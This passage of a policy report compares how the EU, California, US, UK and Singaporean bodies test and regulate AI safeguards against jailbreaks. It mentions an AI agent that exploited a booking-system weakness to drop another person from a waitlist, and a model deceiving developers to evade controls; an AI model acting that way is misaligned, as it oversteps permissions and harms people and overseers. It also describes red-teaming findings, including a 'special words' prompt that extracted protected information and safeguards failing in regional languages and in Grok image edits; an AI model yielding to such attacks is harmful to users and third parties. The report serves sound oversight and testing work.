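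The forum handles conflicting interests by representing them openly. In November its members elected one co-chair for commercial views, from a Portuguese analytics company, and one for non-commercial views, from a digital rights group, according to the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*. They then discussed AI companions and AI agents as possible subjects for advice. A company can reasonably argue there that a jailbreak rule would block too many harmless requests, as long as someone with no commercial interest decides whether the claim is true.

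### California's working group and SB 53

In California, much of an expert group's advice became law within about three months. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the largest AI models, in September 2024 and then asked academics and policy specialists to suggest a better approach. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, led the group, called the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models.

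The group published its final report on 17 June 2025 and did not endorse a particular bill. State senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, was already working on a narrower bill, SB 53, which included whistleblower protections and plans for a public computing cluster. In July he added transparency and incident-reporting requirements, and Newsom signed the bill on 29 September. The table compares the group's main recommendations with the final law.

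| Subject | The working group's advice | What SB 53 does |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Companies should publish more about their safety practices and tests | Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model |
| Outside testing | Encourage independent assessments and protect researchers who test models in good faith | Large developers must disclose how far they used outside assessors; no required audit and no new protection for researchers |
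| Whistleblowers | Protect them, and consider including contractors | Protects employees who work on the most serious safety risks |
| Incidents | Require reports from developers and accept voluntary ones from users | Developers must report critical incidents; members of the public may report them too |
| Companies covered | Be wary of thresholds based on a developer's size, and combine computing power with other measures | Covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations; the strictest duties apply to developers with revenue above $500 million |

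The biggest gap is in outside testing. Wiener's July version would have required yearly independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed this requirement before the final vote. The law's strictest duties also depend on a developer's revenue, despite the group's doubts about thresholds based on company size. A small company with a very capable model and weak safeguards would be exempt from most of the requirements.

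SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to explain how the company assesses catastrophic risks, what safeguards it applies and how it judges whether they are adequate, but the law sets no minimum resistance to jailbreaks. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a company's failure to follow its own framework. A company could therefore be penalized if it promised 40 hours of attacks by outside testers before each release and stopped after ten. Companies have a reason to promise little, because a commitment to "appropriate testing" would be much harder to enforce.

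Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Most categories of incident involve actual harm, such as a death or injury after a developer loses control of a model. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test meant to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

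The jailbreak of Fable 5 would probably not have met the definition, because nobody is known to have suffered harm and the model didn't deceive Anthropic. Whether OpenAI's breakout would have met it is less clear. It happened during an evaluation, but lawyers could argue about whether the evaluation was meant to provoke deception, and about how much catastrophic risk it revealed. The definition covers more than injuries, but it leaves out a universal jailbreak that a researcher finds before any criminal does.

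The working group deserves only part of the credit for SB 53. The law's opening findings cite the group, and Wiener expanded the bill within weeks of its final report. But SB 1047 would already have required published safety plans, incident reports and audits, and protected whistleblowers. The group's support for these ideas, together with Wiener's decision to drop SB 1047's broader duty to prevent serious harm, made it easier for the governor, who had vetoed SB 1047, to sign SB 53.

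That political cover mattered a lot, and an in-house testing team might have struggled to provide it. The group had prominent leaders from outside the government, one client who had asked for its advice, and a legislator ready to use it. It could recommend that companies publish their test results without testing a model itself. It didn't address what result was good enough, which would have required much more technical work.

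### Federal advice without a bill

The US federal government has had outside advisers on AI for longer than California, but less of their advice has become law. Congress provided for the National AI Advisory Committee in a law that took effect in January 2021. Its first members included Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and James Manyika of Google. In November 2023 the committee recommended a system for reporting harmful AI incidents, much like the one California later adopted. Congress didn't turn the recommendation into a general duty on AI developers, whereas in California a legislator had a bill that could include the proposal.

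The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology is closer to political leaders. President Trump re-established it in January 2025 and chose two of his technology advisers, David Sacks and Michael Kratsios, to lead it. The council has been asked for a report on AI risks. Its members include Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, who would be ineligible for the EU's Scientific Panel because his company provides AI models.

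Members like these know what it costs to build and protect a frontier model, and the president may listen to them more readily than to 60 academics. They also have billions of dollars at stake in how the government describes the risks. If the report discusses jailbreaks, it should say who tested the safeguards and which members helped write that passage.

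## Technology teams inside consumer, competition and online safety regulators

Consumer, competition and online safety regulators have legal powers to make companies fix faults in AI models, whereas expert panels can only point them out. These powers come mostly from general laws that don't mention frontier models. Some regulators have hired engineers and data scientists to work on live cases alongside their lawyers. This section covers teams at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), two British regulators and the European Commission. In January 2026, one of the British regulators and the Commission opened cases about the same failure of AI safeguards, after users of the social network X got its chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs.

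### What an engineer does on a case

An engineer's first job is often to preserve evidence. A company can change a model or its filters overnight, and then nobody outside the company can reproduce the original fault. Engineers know which records the lawyers should order the company to keep, such as the version of the model that was running and the logs of blocked requests.

The team then tries to reproduce the fault. Investigators open test accounts, behave like ordinary users and record each prompt and answer. They have to repeat the prompts, because a model that refuses once may comply later, as Llama 2-7B did. But making sexual images of children is generally a crime, even in a test, so a team without legal protection may have to rely on the company's logs instead of running those tests.

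Next, the engineers look for the cause. A chatbot may produce a forbidden image because its developer never trained it to refuse, because a filter missed the request, or because users could reach the model by a route that had no filter. Each cause needs a different fix. An order to "prevent all such images" would have the same flaw as a ban on jailbreaks, so the engineers help the lawyers write an order the company can carry out. Later they repeat the tests to check whether the company has complied.

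UK AISI's testers do some of the same work, but they only have to convince a developer that wants to fix its product, whereas a regulator's team may have to convince a court while the company's own engineers dispute every test.

### The FTC's Office of Technology

The FTC enforces consumer protection and competition law in most of the US economy. It launched its Office of Technology in February 2023 under Stephanie Nguyen, its chief technology officer, and promised the office its own staff and resources. Nguyen said in PopSci's *The FTC is trying to get more tech-savvy* that technology was changing too fast for a "case-by-case approach". The Washington Times (2023) quoted her as saying that the team might examine claims about an AI product to see whether it was "oozing with snake oil".

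Several of the FTC's AI cases have been of this kind. In April 2025 it accused Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text, of advertising 98% accuracy when independent testing had found 53% on general text. The settlement barred the company from making such claims without reliable evidence. This rule is workable because a company can test its product before advertising it and the FTC can ask for the results. It would also work for a developer that advertised its chatbot as impossible to jailbreak.

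A developer that openly admitted its safeguards were weak would be harder to pursue. The FTC would have to show that the weakness was likely to cause substantial injury, that people couldn't reasonably avoid it, and that the product's benefits didn't outweigh the injury.

The FTC made that argument against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid in December 2023. The FTC said the company had never properly tested the accuracy of its facial recognition system, which had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. The settlement banned Rite Aid from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years and required it to delete the images it had collected and any models built from them. If Rite Aid later used a similar system, it would have to test the system before deployment and at least once a year afterwards.

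An inspector can check all of this, though it is hard to tell how much of it the Office of Technology wrote. The FTC had already ordered the maker of a photo app, Everalbum, to delete its facial recognition models in 2021, before the office existed. Deletion would also do little about an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

The FTC describes the office's staff as specialists in fields such as security, software engineering and machine learning, who support investigations and advise on policy. The office still existed in 2026, but its staff size is unclear. Ian Mason was its acting head in December 2025 and still had that title in May 2026, according to the FTC's *Bureau Directors*. In testimony to a Senate committee, the FTC (2026) named four components that carry out its consumer protection and competition work, and the Office of Technology wasn't one of them. The testimony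 may have left out supporting offices, but it is not evidence that the technologists have become central to the agency. They have had weak periods before; the FTC's *Organization Chart* (2020) shows the chief technologist post as vacant.

New leaders can also cancel a remedy that technologists helped to justify. In December 2024 the FTC finalised an order against Rytr, an AI writing service that could produce fake customer reviews. A year later, with different commissioners in charge, it set the order aside, citing President Trump's AI Action Plan.

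### Google's cookie tests in Britain

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) started building its data, technology and analytics unit in 2018. The unit employs data scientists, engineers, behavioural scientists and specialists in recovering digital evidence. Its technical staff shaped a remedy in the CMA's work on Google's Chrome browser, for example, although that case did not concern AI safeguards.

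Google planned to replace third-party cookies, small files that let advertisers follow people from one website to another, with its own tools for advertisers. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) worried that rival advertising firms would lose data while Google kept plenty of its own. In February 2022 it accepted legally binding commitments from Google not to remove the cookies until the CMA's competition concerns had been resolved, and to involve the CMA in testing the replacements.

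The CMA then told advertising firms how to run an experiment comparing three groups of Chrome users: those who still had third-party cookies, those who had only Google's new tools, and those who had neither. Comparing the first two groups would show what advertisers would lose by switching from cookies to the new tools, and comparing the last two would show how much the tools helped. In January 2024 Google switched off third-party cookies for 1% of Chrome users so that firms could run the comparison. An independent trustee and a technical expert monitored whether Google kept its promises.

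A regulator could use a similar arrangement for jailbreaks by agreeing the tests with the company before release, having an outsider watch them, and making the release depend on the results. Google's commitments set no pass mark, so the CMA still had to judge whether the results were good enough. It never reached a final judgement, because Google dropped its plan to remove the cookies and the CMA released Google from the commitments in October 2025. But the commitments had given the CMA a say before the change reached everyone, which is rare for a regulator.

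### Test accounts in London and algorithm inspections in Seville

Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, enforces the Online Safety Act. Its researchers learn much about online services by opening accounts and using them as members of the public would. Ofcom's *Transparency notice* (2023, since updated) describes accounts with fictional identities, including children's, and tests of the age checks on pornography sites. For some compliance work, researchers can use accounts that nobody can trace to Ofcom, so companies can't give them special treatment.

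One project planned for summer 2026 comes closer to testing AI safeguards. Ofcom's researchers would send queries to paid search and generative AI services to see whether the answers could harm children, and the results would go into a report on harmful content. This would let Ofcom find weak safeguards without waiting for a scandal, but only in products already on sale.

The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency (ECAT) is part of the European Commission's research service and helps the Commission enforce the Digital Services Act. ECAT opened in April 2023. SwissCore's *Big Tech algorithms are now under close observation* reported that ECAT would have about 30 to 40 people in Seville by the end of that year, including social scientists and lawyers as well as AI specialists. There is no good recent figure for the size of its staff. They inspect the algorithms that decide what people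 see on large platforms and research those algorithms' long-term effects.

ECAT can draw on better access than a test account provides, because the Act lets the Commission make large platforms explain their algorithms and open them to inspection. In January 2025, the Commission asked X for access to technical interfaces so that it could examine directly how content spreads there. In November 2026, it preliminarily found that TikTok had breached the Act because its recommendations draw users into "rabbit holes" (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*). The Commission created ECAT to help with questions like this, but outsiders usually can't tell which parts of a finding came from its engineers.

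### Grok and the undressed photographs

In late 2025 and early 2026, X users could ask Grok with a short prompt to undress a real person in a photograph. The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok*, citing the New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, reports that Grok produced at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, also counts at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse.

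The users generally didn't need to jailbreak Grok because a plain request was enough, so UK AISI's measure of expert hours would have been of little use here. Vergnolle cites a report, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025.

Ofcom (2026) contacted X on 5 January, opened a formal investigation a week later and sent legally binding requests for information the week after that. In mid-January X restricted the editing of images of real people in revealing clothing. But LBC reported that Guardian reporters could still get Grok Imagine, the Grok chatbot's image and video tool, to undress women. When they asked it to put the women in bikinis, it made videos of them taking off their clothes. Reuters journalists also got sexualised pictures after X's announcements. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content*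 (2026) adds that in Reuters' tests Grok complied even when users said that the people shown had not consented.

Ofcom's researchers ran their own tests of X and Grok in February and March, using Ofcom-managed accounts. Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications announced a behavioural audit of X and Grok* dates the announcement to 17 February, about a month after the journalists had shown that the restrictions didn't fully work. Ofcom needs longer than a newspaper, which can publish a screenshot the same day, because its evidence has to be hard for X's lawyers to discredit. But the faults are easiest to reproduce in the first weeks of a case like this, so Ofcom could have a standing plan for testing a chatbot as soon as it opens an investigation.

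Ofcom hasn't published the results, but in October it disclosed one technical fault, described in its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026). Under specific conditions, users whose accounts X had not verified as adult could get past the age gate and see pornography. Ofcom told X, which fixed the fault immediately. Ofcom then set aside the part of the case about protecting children from pornography, without deciding whether X had broken the law, and concentrated on illegal content. The fault wasn't directly related to the reports about Grok, and Ofcom didn't say whether it found the fault through its researchers' accounts or X's documents.

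To preserve evidence, the European Commission ordered X in early January to keep its internal documents about Grok until the end of 2026. It opened a formal case on 26 January. The Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) sets out two main questions: whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its platform, and whether it sent the Commission a special risk report before launching features that would greatly change those risks.

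The second question needs little technical judgement, because the Commission knows whether it received a report before the launch. X could argue it didn't have to send one. None of its three annual risk reports assessed Grok either, according to Vergnolle, and one classed the spread of child sexual abuse images as a "low risk item". She concludes that Grok was either part of X's service or a related system, so X should have included it. If the Commission agrees, other platforms will find it harder to leave a chatbot out of their reports.

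| | Ofcom | European Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Securing evidence | Binding requests for information from the week after it opened the case | An order to keep documents about Grok until the end of 2026 |
| Technical work made public | Tests with Ofcom's own accounts; a fault in X's age gate | No published test of Grok, and no stated role for ECAT |
| Main legal question | Did X assess the risk of illegal content and take proportionate measures against it? | Did X assess and reduce Grok's risks, and report them before launch? |
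| Latest known position | Open in October, with no provisional finding | Undecided in early December |
| Largest possible fine | £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher | 6% of worldwide turnover |

Neither regulator has publicly ordered X to change Grok's safeguards. X introduced its restrictions while under investigation and amid a public scandal, so the regulators can claim some credit, but nobody can separate their influence from that of the bad publicity. The News International reports that Ofcom disclosed further restrictions on Grok in October. Without the results of a repeat test, outsiders can't tell how well these restrictions work.

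Neither law requires perfect safeguards. The Online Safety Act, for example, requires X to take "proportionate" measures to keep people from encountering illegal images. If a user got past the safeguards once, that wouldn't prove X had broken this rule, but a chatbot that edits images to undress people on request is much stronger evidence. Cases will be harder to judge when a platform has made a serious effort and skilled users still succeed, because neither law states how hard safeguards must be to bypass.

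A separate agreement between Ofcom and X shows that reviewing reports on time doesn't guarantee the right decisions. In May 2026 X promised Ofcom (2026) that it would meet targets for how quickly it reviews reports of illegal hate and terrorist content, and that it would submit performance data every quarter for 12 months. X's first report to Ofcom showed that it had met the targets, but Ofcom still had serious concerns about how X handled the content.

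### Gaps in the law

Ofcom's powers over Grok depend on where people use it. Ofcom can investigate images that people share on X, but in this case it can't investigate the standalone Grok service for creating illegal images. The Online Safety Act doesn't cover a chatbot that talks to one person at a time, doesn't search the web and can't make pornography. So the same model, with the same weak safeguards, can be subject to the Act in one app and largely outside it in another.

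The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces British data protection law, can look further into the product because the images used people's personal data. Its investigation covers both X and xAI, the developer of Grok, including whether they built appropriate safeguards into the chatbot, according to the law firm Macfarlanes. If someone jailbroke a chatbot in private to get instructions for a biological weapon, there might be no shared content for Ofcom to investigate and no misuse of personal data for the Commissioner. Engineers at either body might then have no case to work on, even if they understood the danger.

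Lawmakers have started to fill some gaps. Since February 2026 it has been a crime in the UK to create an intimate image of someone without their consent. In September Ofcom (2026) warned platforms that they had weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of these images and deepfakes. An EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect in the first week of December. Vergnolle asks whether Europe needs another rule or should enforce the ones it has. For X, enforcement looks more urgent, since existing duties seem to cover Grok. In Britain, though, Ofcom has identified a gap in its powers that stricter enforcement can't fix.

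### Late but binding

These regulators mostly act after people have been hurt, and they rarely see a model before the public does. The EU's duty to report major new features before launch is a partial exception, but it depends on a company admitting that a feature is risky. Google's commitments to the CMA went further, because Google agreed to hold back a change until the regulator had considered the test results. A settlement with an AI company could set the same condition for releasing its next model.

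Cases also take a long time. The Commission opened an investigation of Meta in April 2024 and took more than two and a half years to reach preliminary findings on scam adverts, some of which used AI to impersonate public figures. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), which announced the findings on 3 December 2026, suggests remedies that engineers could test, including verifying advertisers and letting users report large numbers of suspected scams. Meta can still contest the findings, so neither they nor the suggested remedies are binding yet.

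Political pressure can slow a case further or weaken its outcome. Vergnolle describes intense pressure from the US administration on European regulators to scale back enforcement of the Digital Services Act. The Commission still has to apply the Act. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million for breaking transparency rules, according to RPC's *Online safety regulators investigate X over Grok AI chatbot images*. In July 2026 it approved X's plan for complying with the Act, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026).

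Even in fairly small cases, regulators can force changes that bodies relying on voluntary testing could only request. In September, Ofcom fined a pornography provider £700,000 for having no age checks, and the provider introduced them (Ofcom, 2026). Ofcom fined it another £30,000 for failing to answer a binding request for information.

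## Singapore: testing tools and voluntary frameworks

Singapore relies mainly on voluntary guidance to make AI products safe. Its officials run tests, publish the tools and turn much of what they learn into instructions that companies can follow before releasing a product. They have focused more on applications, such as customer service chatbots, than on the frontier models behind them.

### Who tests and who writes

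The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) regulates telecoms and media, promotes the digital industry and writes most of the government's AI guidance. In 2023 it set up the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary that develops free testing tools with companies. The foundation has more than 200 members, including Google, Microsoft and Salesforce, according to IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026).

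Singapore's AI Safety Institute (Singapore AISI) is at Nanyang Technological University, whereas UK AISI is part of a ministry. Singapore AISI studies how to test AI models and leads some of the tests that governments run jointly. The Cyber Security Agency publishes guidance on protecting AI systems from attack. GovTech, the agency that builds the government's digital services, offers public bodies a service for testing their chatbots.

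Technical and policy staff work together on particular documents, such as the Starter Kit, for which IMDA took advice from AI specialists at the Cyber Security Agency and GovTech. AI Verify Foundation's *Starter Kit Cookbooks* notes that these agencies had already developed and run AI tests for the government, so people who had seen chatbots fail could influence the text before IMDA published it. Private firms did much of the other testing behind the kit. Singapore therefore depends less than Britain on recruiting testers into government, and more on companies' willingness to share what they find.

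### Testing in Asian languages

In November and December 2024, IMDA and Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that organises AI testing, ran a red-teaming challenge to look for cultural bias in language models. More than 350 people in nine countries took part, according to Singapore AISI's *IMDA’s AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2025). They used English and eight Asian languages, including Hindi, Chinese and Malay, according to a newspaper story on the reading site Magzter. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Executive Summary* says that no single organisation could test across so many languages and cultures.

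The participants tested four models: Anthropic's Claude 3.5, Meta's Llama, Cohere's Aya, and SEA-LION, which a Singaporean government programme built for Southeast Asian languages. Nearly 70% of the biased answers were in regional languages (Campaign Asia, *Nearly 70% of bias incidents in AI LLMs occur in regional languages*), and 86.1% appeared after a single prompt.

The 70% figure is a share of incidents, so its meaning depends on how many prompts people wrote in each language. If they wrote half in English and half in regional languages, a regional-language prompt was about 2.3 times as likely to get a biased answer (70 ÷ 30). If they wrote 70% of their prompts in regional languages, the two groups of prompts were equally likely to get one. The single-prompt figure shows that most of these failures needed no elaborate attack, so they are better evidence of how the models treat ordinary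 users than of how well their safeguards resist jailbreaks.

A second challenge, in 2026, was closer to jailbreaking. More than 80 people from 14 countries tried to make AI applications reveal protected information, according to IMDA's *SG AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge 2026 Key Observations* (2026). One simple approach was asking, "Do you know any special words?" In some languages, the AI didn't treat "special words" and "secret phrase" as equivalent, which could make its safeguards easier to bypass. IMDA suggests that the models were trained on less data in those languages.

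The full report found that the weakness was more pronounced in regional languages than in English, according to GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk*. Under a rule on jailbreaks, a company that tests only in English could therefore pass and still sell a chatbot that leaks secrets in another language.

### From models to applications

IMDA released Project Moonshot, a free toolkit, as an open beta on 31 May 2024 so that companies could run such tests themselves. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Singapore launches generative AI testing toolkit Project Moonshot* (2024) describes the toolkit as one of the first open-source tools to combine benchmarks and red-teaming. A company connects its application, chooses a set of tests and gets a grade from A to E.

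Some of these tests need another AI model to judge the answers. The example in the AI Verify Foundation's *Run Starter Kit for LLM-based App Testing* uses OpenAI's GPT-4o. Success rates depend heavily on the judge, so two companies' results are comparable only if they used the same judge.

In February 2025, IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation started the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which paired organisations already using generative AI with specialist testing firms. The foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* argues that most AI testing had focused on models, although connecting a model to a company's data and software creates more ways for things to go wrong. For example, a chatbot could leak customer records that the underlying model doesn't have on its own.

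More than 33 companies from ten industries took part, and the organisers published 17 case studies that May, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *AI Assurance Roundtable*. Three of the studies that IMDA later used in the Starter Kit involved deliberate attacks.

- **A manufacturer's chatbot.** The testing firm Vulcan tried to extract confidential product details in English and Chinese. It found that safeguards could hold in English and fail in Chinese. Jailbreaks based on role play worked best.
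- **Customer service chatbots.** Fourtitude, which supplies chatbots to businesses in Southeast Asia, wrote 68 questions on subjects such as race and religion. The testing firm AIDX used language models to turn them into 680 attack prompts and applied ten attack techniques.
- **A scam-checking service.** CheckMate is a volunteer-run service on WhatsApp. The British firm Advai first used public test sets, including 300 prompts from one and 100 from another, and then 386 that people had written for this service. Advai needed the tailored prompts to look for weaknesses specific to CheckMate.

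The pilot also showed that people were essential at every stage, from choosing the tests to reading the results, according to EDB's *Initiative by IMDA, AI Verify Foundation tests AI accuracy, trustworthiness*. Shameek Kundu, who heads the foundation, said the technology was "not good enough for us to blindly trust". The companies had volunteered and may have been more careful than most, so their results are better evidence of how to test an application than of how safe the average one is.

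### What the Starter Kit counts as passing

IMDA put these lessons into its Starter Kit. A draft, open for comment until June 2025, covered four risks, including false answers and vulnerability to attack prompts. Version 1.0, published in January 2026 after feedback from more than 60 companies, added the risk of biased decisions.

The kit asks companies to test their applications against jailbreaks typed in by a user and against hijacking through a document or web page that the application reads. For jailbreaks, companies should combine a range of attack techniques with the harmful results that matter most for their product. A bank, for instance, might use the techniques to request another customer's card number. Companies should vary the difficulty of the attacks and repeat at least some of them.

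IMDA recommends testing with both a fixed set of prompts and red-teaming that adapts to the answers. If attacks succeed, the company should find out whether the filters or the application's standing instructions failed, fix the problem and test again. It should also check how often the filters block harmless requests.

The kit sets no common pass mark. "Each organisation must determine their own threshold for their apps," it says, because a medical chatbot needs to meet a higher standard than one that answers general enquiries. The organisation should choose the threshold before testing and may change it afterwards only with evidence and a written record.

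The kit is much stricter about the worst failures. It recommends a threshold of zero failures on benchmark tests for illegal content, such as terrorist material, and for high-stakes topics such as self-harm. This is workable, unlike a rule that models must not be jailbroken, because the company only has to avoid failures on a fixed set of prompts. It can run them in advance, and others can repeat the test.

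IMDA admits that an application that passes may still fail in rare cases. If failures are independent, an application that fails on 1% of prompts has about a 5% chance of handling 300 of them without a failure (0.99^300). A clean result on 300 prompts is therefore good evidence that the failure rate on similar prompts is below about 1%. The company would need a clean result on about 3,000 prompts to be equally confident that the rate is below 0.1%. Neither test would reveal much about attacks unlike those in the set.

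The kit does include one number, from GovTech's testing service, Litmus, which puts 1,600 prompts to a government chatbot and by default requires 95% of the answers to be safe. A chatbot could therefore give 80 unsafe answers and still reach the threshold. The kit's reasoning is that most users aren't attackers and that no application can stop every inventive attack. That is sensible for answers that would merely embarrass an agency, but it would be a poor standard for help with a weapon, since an attacker needs only one prompt that works and can share it with others. GovTech allows for this by requiring an investigation of even a single failure that could seriously mislead or harm the public.

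Even so, the kit gives Singaporean officials a numerical threshold, a reason for it and a description of the test. The EU's Code of Practice requires "sufficiently robust" safeguards but gives no number. However, agencies can change the Litmus default, and it applies to government chatbots, for which it is much easier to set a threshold than for frontier models.

### Guidance for AI agents

On 22 January 2026, Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development, announced a Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI at the World Economic Forum in Davos, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The framework is guidance for organisations that use AI agents. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026) lists the framework's four parts: assess and limit the risks in advance, make people meaningfully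 accountable, put technical controls in place, and help users act responsibly.

Singapore's framework for agentic AI is voluntary, but organisations are still legally accountable for what their AI agents do (Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*). IMDA revised the framework in May 2026, adding case studies of how organisations had applied its advice (AI Verify Foundation's *Resource Library*).

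In October IMDA published a second starter kit, for testing agents. IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, gave the example of an agent asked to book a gym class in Australia. The agent found a weakness in the booking system and removed another person from the waiting list (Chee 2026, *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents*). A tester who checked only whether the agent completed its task might have missed this. In the kit, IMDA therefore tells testers to examine the tools the agent used, the information it opened, the decisions it made and whether it stayed within its permissions. This should also help to catch hijacking, because a hijacked agent may both finish its original task and carry out the attacker's instructions.

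According to AsiaOne's *No single safeguard is sufficient* (2026), IMDA based the agent kit partly on work by Singapore AISI and the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, a testing programme. IMDA also consulted more than 20 companies. Some recommendations in Singapore's guidance are more closely linked to its tests than others.

| Recommendation | Evidence behind it | Strength of the link |
|---|---|---|
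| Test a chatbot in every language it supports | Vulcan's test of the manufacturer's chatbot | Direct; the recommendation came from the test |
| Add tailored attacks to public test sets | Advai's test of CheckMate | Strong; the Starter Kit uses it as an example |
| Choose a threshold that suits the product | GovTech's experience with Litmus | Moderate; it rests on practice and judgement |
| Examine each step an agent takes | Work by Singapore AISI and the sandbox, and real incidents | Probably strong, but less specific |
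| Make people accountable for agents | Earlier governance frameworks | Weak; this is mainly a policy choice |

### Joint tests with other governments

Singapore also develops test methods with other countries. The US centre founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. The network's ten members include Singapore, the United Kingdom, the European Union, Japan and Kenya.

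The network's second joint exercise, in early 2025, addressed the language problem that IMDA had found in its first challenge. Singapore AISI's *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* says that Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led the exercise. The testers evaluated two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B), in ten languages, from English and French to Telugu and Kiswahili. They translated more than 6,000 prompts covering privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. An AI judge and human reviewers assessed the answers.

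The strength of the safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm. The AI judge's reliability varied too, so a low failure rate in one language could mean either that the safeguards held or that the judge missed unsafe answers. The testers recommended translations that fit the local culture, clearer instructions for human reviewers and more thorough checks on AI judges. They emphasized these lessons over the scores, which was reasonable because two open-weight models couldn't represent the whole market.

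A third exercise, later in 2025, covered agents. Singapore AISI led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and UK AISI led those on cybersecurity. The aim was again to improve the testing methods, not to rank the models. The exercise gave Singapore some experience with the difficulties of testing agents before IMDA wrote its kit.

The network has since dropped "safety" from its name, as the US centre and UK AISI have, and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) describes the network's focus as the science behind AI evaluation. The network met in San Diego in December 2025 and, in February 2026, published a list of agreed practices and open questions for automated tests.

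A narrower technical purpose probably makes it easier for governments with different politics to keep working together. NIST says the US centre takes part to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". Other members might describe their aims differently, but they can still agree on how to check an AI judge. Even with better methods, a regulator still has to decide how many successful jailbreaks are too many, and the network has no power to make companies use the methods.

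### How far voluntary guidance can go

IMDA has revised its guidance at a pace a legislature would struggle to match. It moved from a draft Starter Kit to a final version in under a year, updated the agent framework after four months and published a kit for testing agents five months after that. It could also change its approach without a political fight when it learned from experience that testing models alone wasn't enough.

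More than 30 companies joined the pilot, and over 60 commented on the draft kit. These figures show interest, but not how many companies use the finished kit or have delayed a product because it failed a test. Companies that write their own thresholds can also set them low, so requiring them to choose a threshold in advance helps only if someone outside the company can ask to see it.

In October 2026 the foundation accredited its first five private testing firms: AIDX, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. It checks their technical skills, operations and finances, and the accreditation lasts a year. Ng stressed that it covers specific skills and doesn't mean a firm can test every kind of AI. Companies without their own testers can now hire an accredited firm, but they don't have to.

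The strongest pressure so far comes from the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the central bank and financial regulator. On 7 October 2026 it issued guidelines on AI risk for all financial institutions, according to Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026). Under the guidelines, institutions should make clear who is accountable for AI, manage its risks from design to retirement, and control the risks of AI supplied by other companies. They can adapt their approach to their own level of risk.

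Breaking MAS guidelines isn't an offence in itself, but MAS can consider a firm's record of following them when it assesses the firm's risks. A bank that depends on its regulator's confidence therefore has a much better reason to comply than an online shop has to use the Starter Kit. Compliance Week's *Singapore regulator tells financial firms to tighten AI oversight* (2026) slightly overstates the legal force of these guidelines by describing them as expectations that firms "must meet" by 7 October 2027.

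The guidelines could also push AI suppliers to use IMDA's tests. A bank has to manage the risks of a chatbot it buys, so it might ask the supplier for test results from an accredited firm. MAS hasn't made this a general requirement, and its main expectations don't set a minimum level of resistance to jailbreaks. MAS is working with the financial industry on safeguards for AI agents (Lim, 2026, *MAS partners finance industry players to develop safeguards for AI agents*) and plans to consult in 2027 on what further guidance firms need (Tan, 2026, *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*).

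Singapore has good reason to keep most of the guidance voluntary. It is a small market, and foreign companies make most of the frontier models its businesses use. If it demanded unusual tests, a developer might release its model there later. Detailed advice helps local companies that build chatbots on these models. They usually can't retrain the model, but they can choose filters and limit access to data. IMDA is also right that a single pass mark would suit few of these products.

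But this argument doesn't apply to the most dangerous misuse. A careless company can ignore the kit, and a criminal can use a model that no Singaporean company has tested. Teo said in October that developers' existing safeguards were insufficient because malicious users can turn to openly available models, according to CNA's *Existing safeguards by AI companies insufficient as models grow more capable* (2026). Neither better testing of chatbots in Singapore nor a law that bound only companies operating there would do much to prevent that.

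The government is considering stronger measures where it does have influence. Teo said it was studying tougher safeguards for high-risk uses of AI (CNA's *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses* (2026)). In September she had suggested that AI might eventually need a safety regime like civil aviation's, with layers of safeguards and standards (Lee's *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust* (2026)). Aircraft makers can't choose their own safety thresholds. Singapore already has accredited testers and a shared toolkit, so it could start by setting binding thresholds for a few high-risk uses and keep the Starter Kit voluntary for everything else.

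## Pay, hiring rules and conflicts of interest

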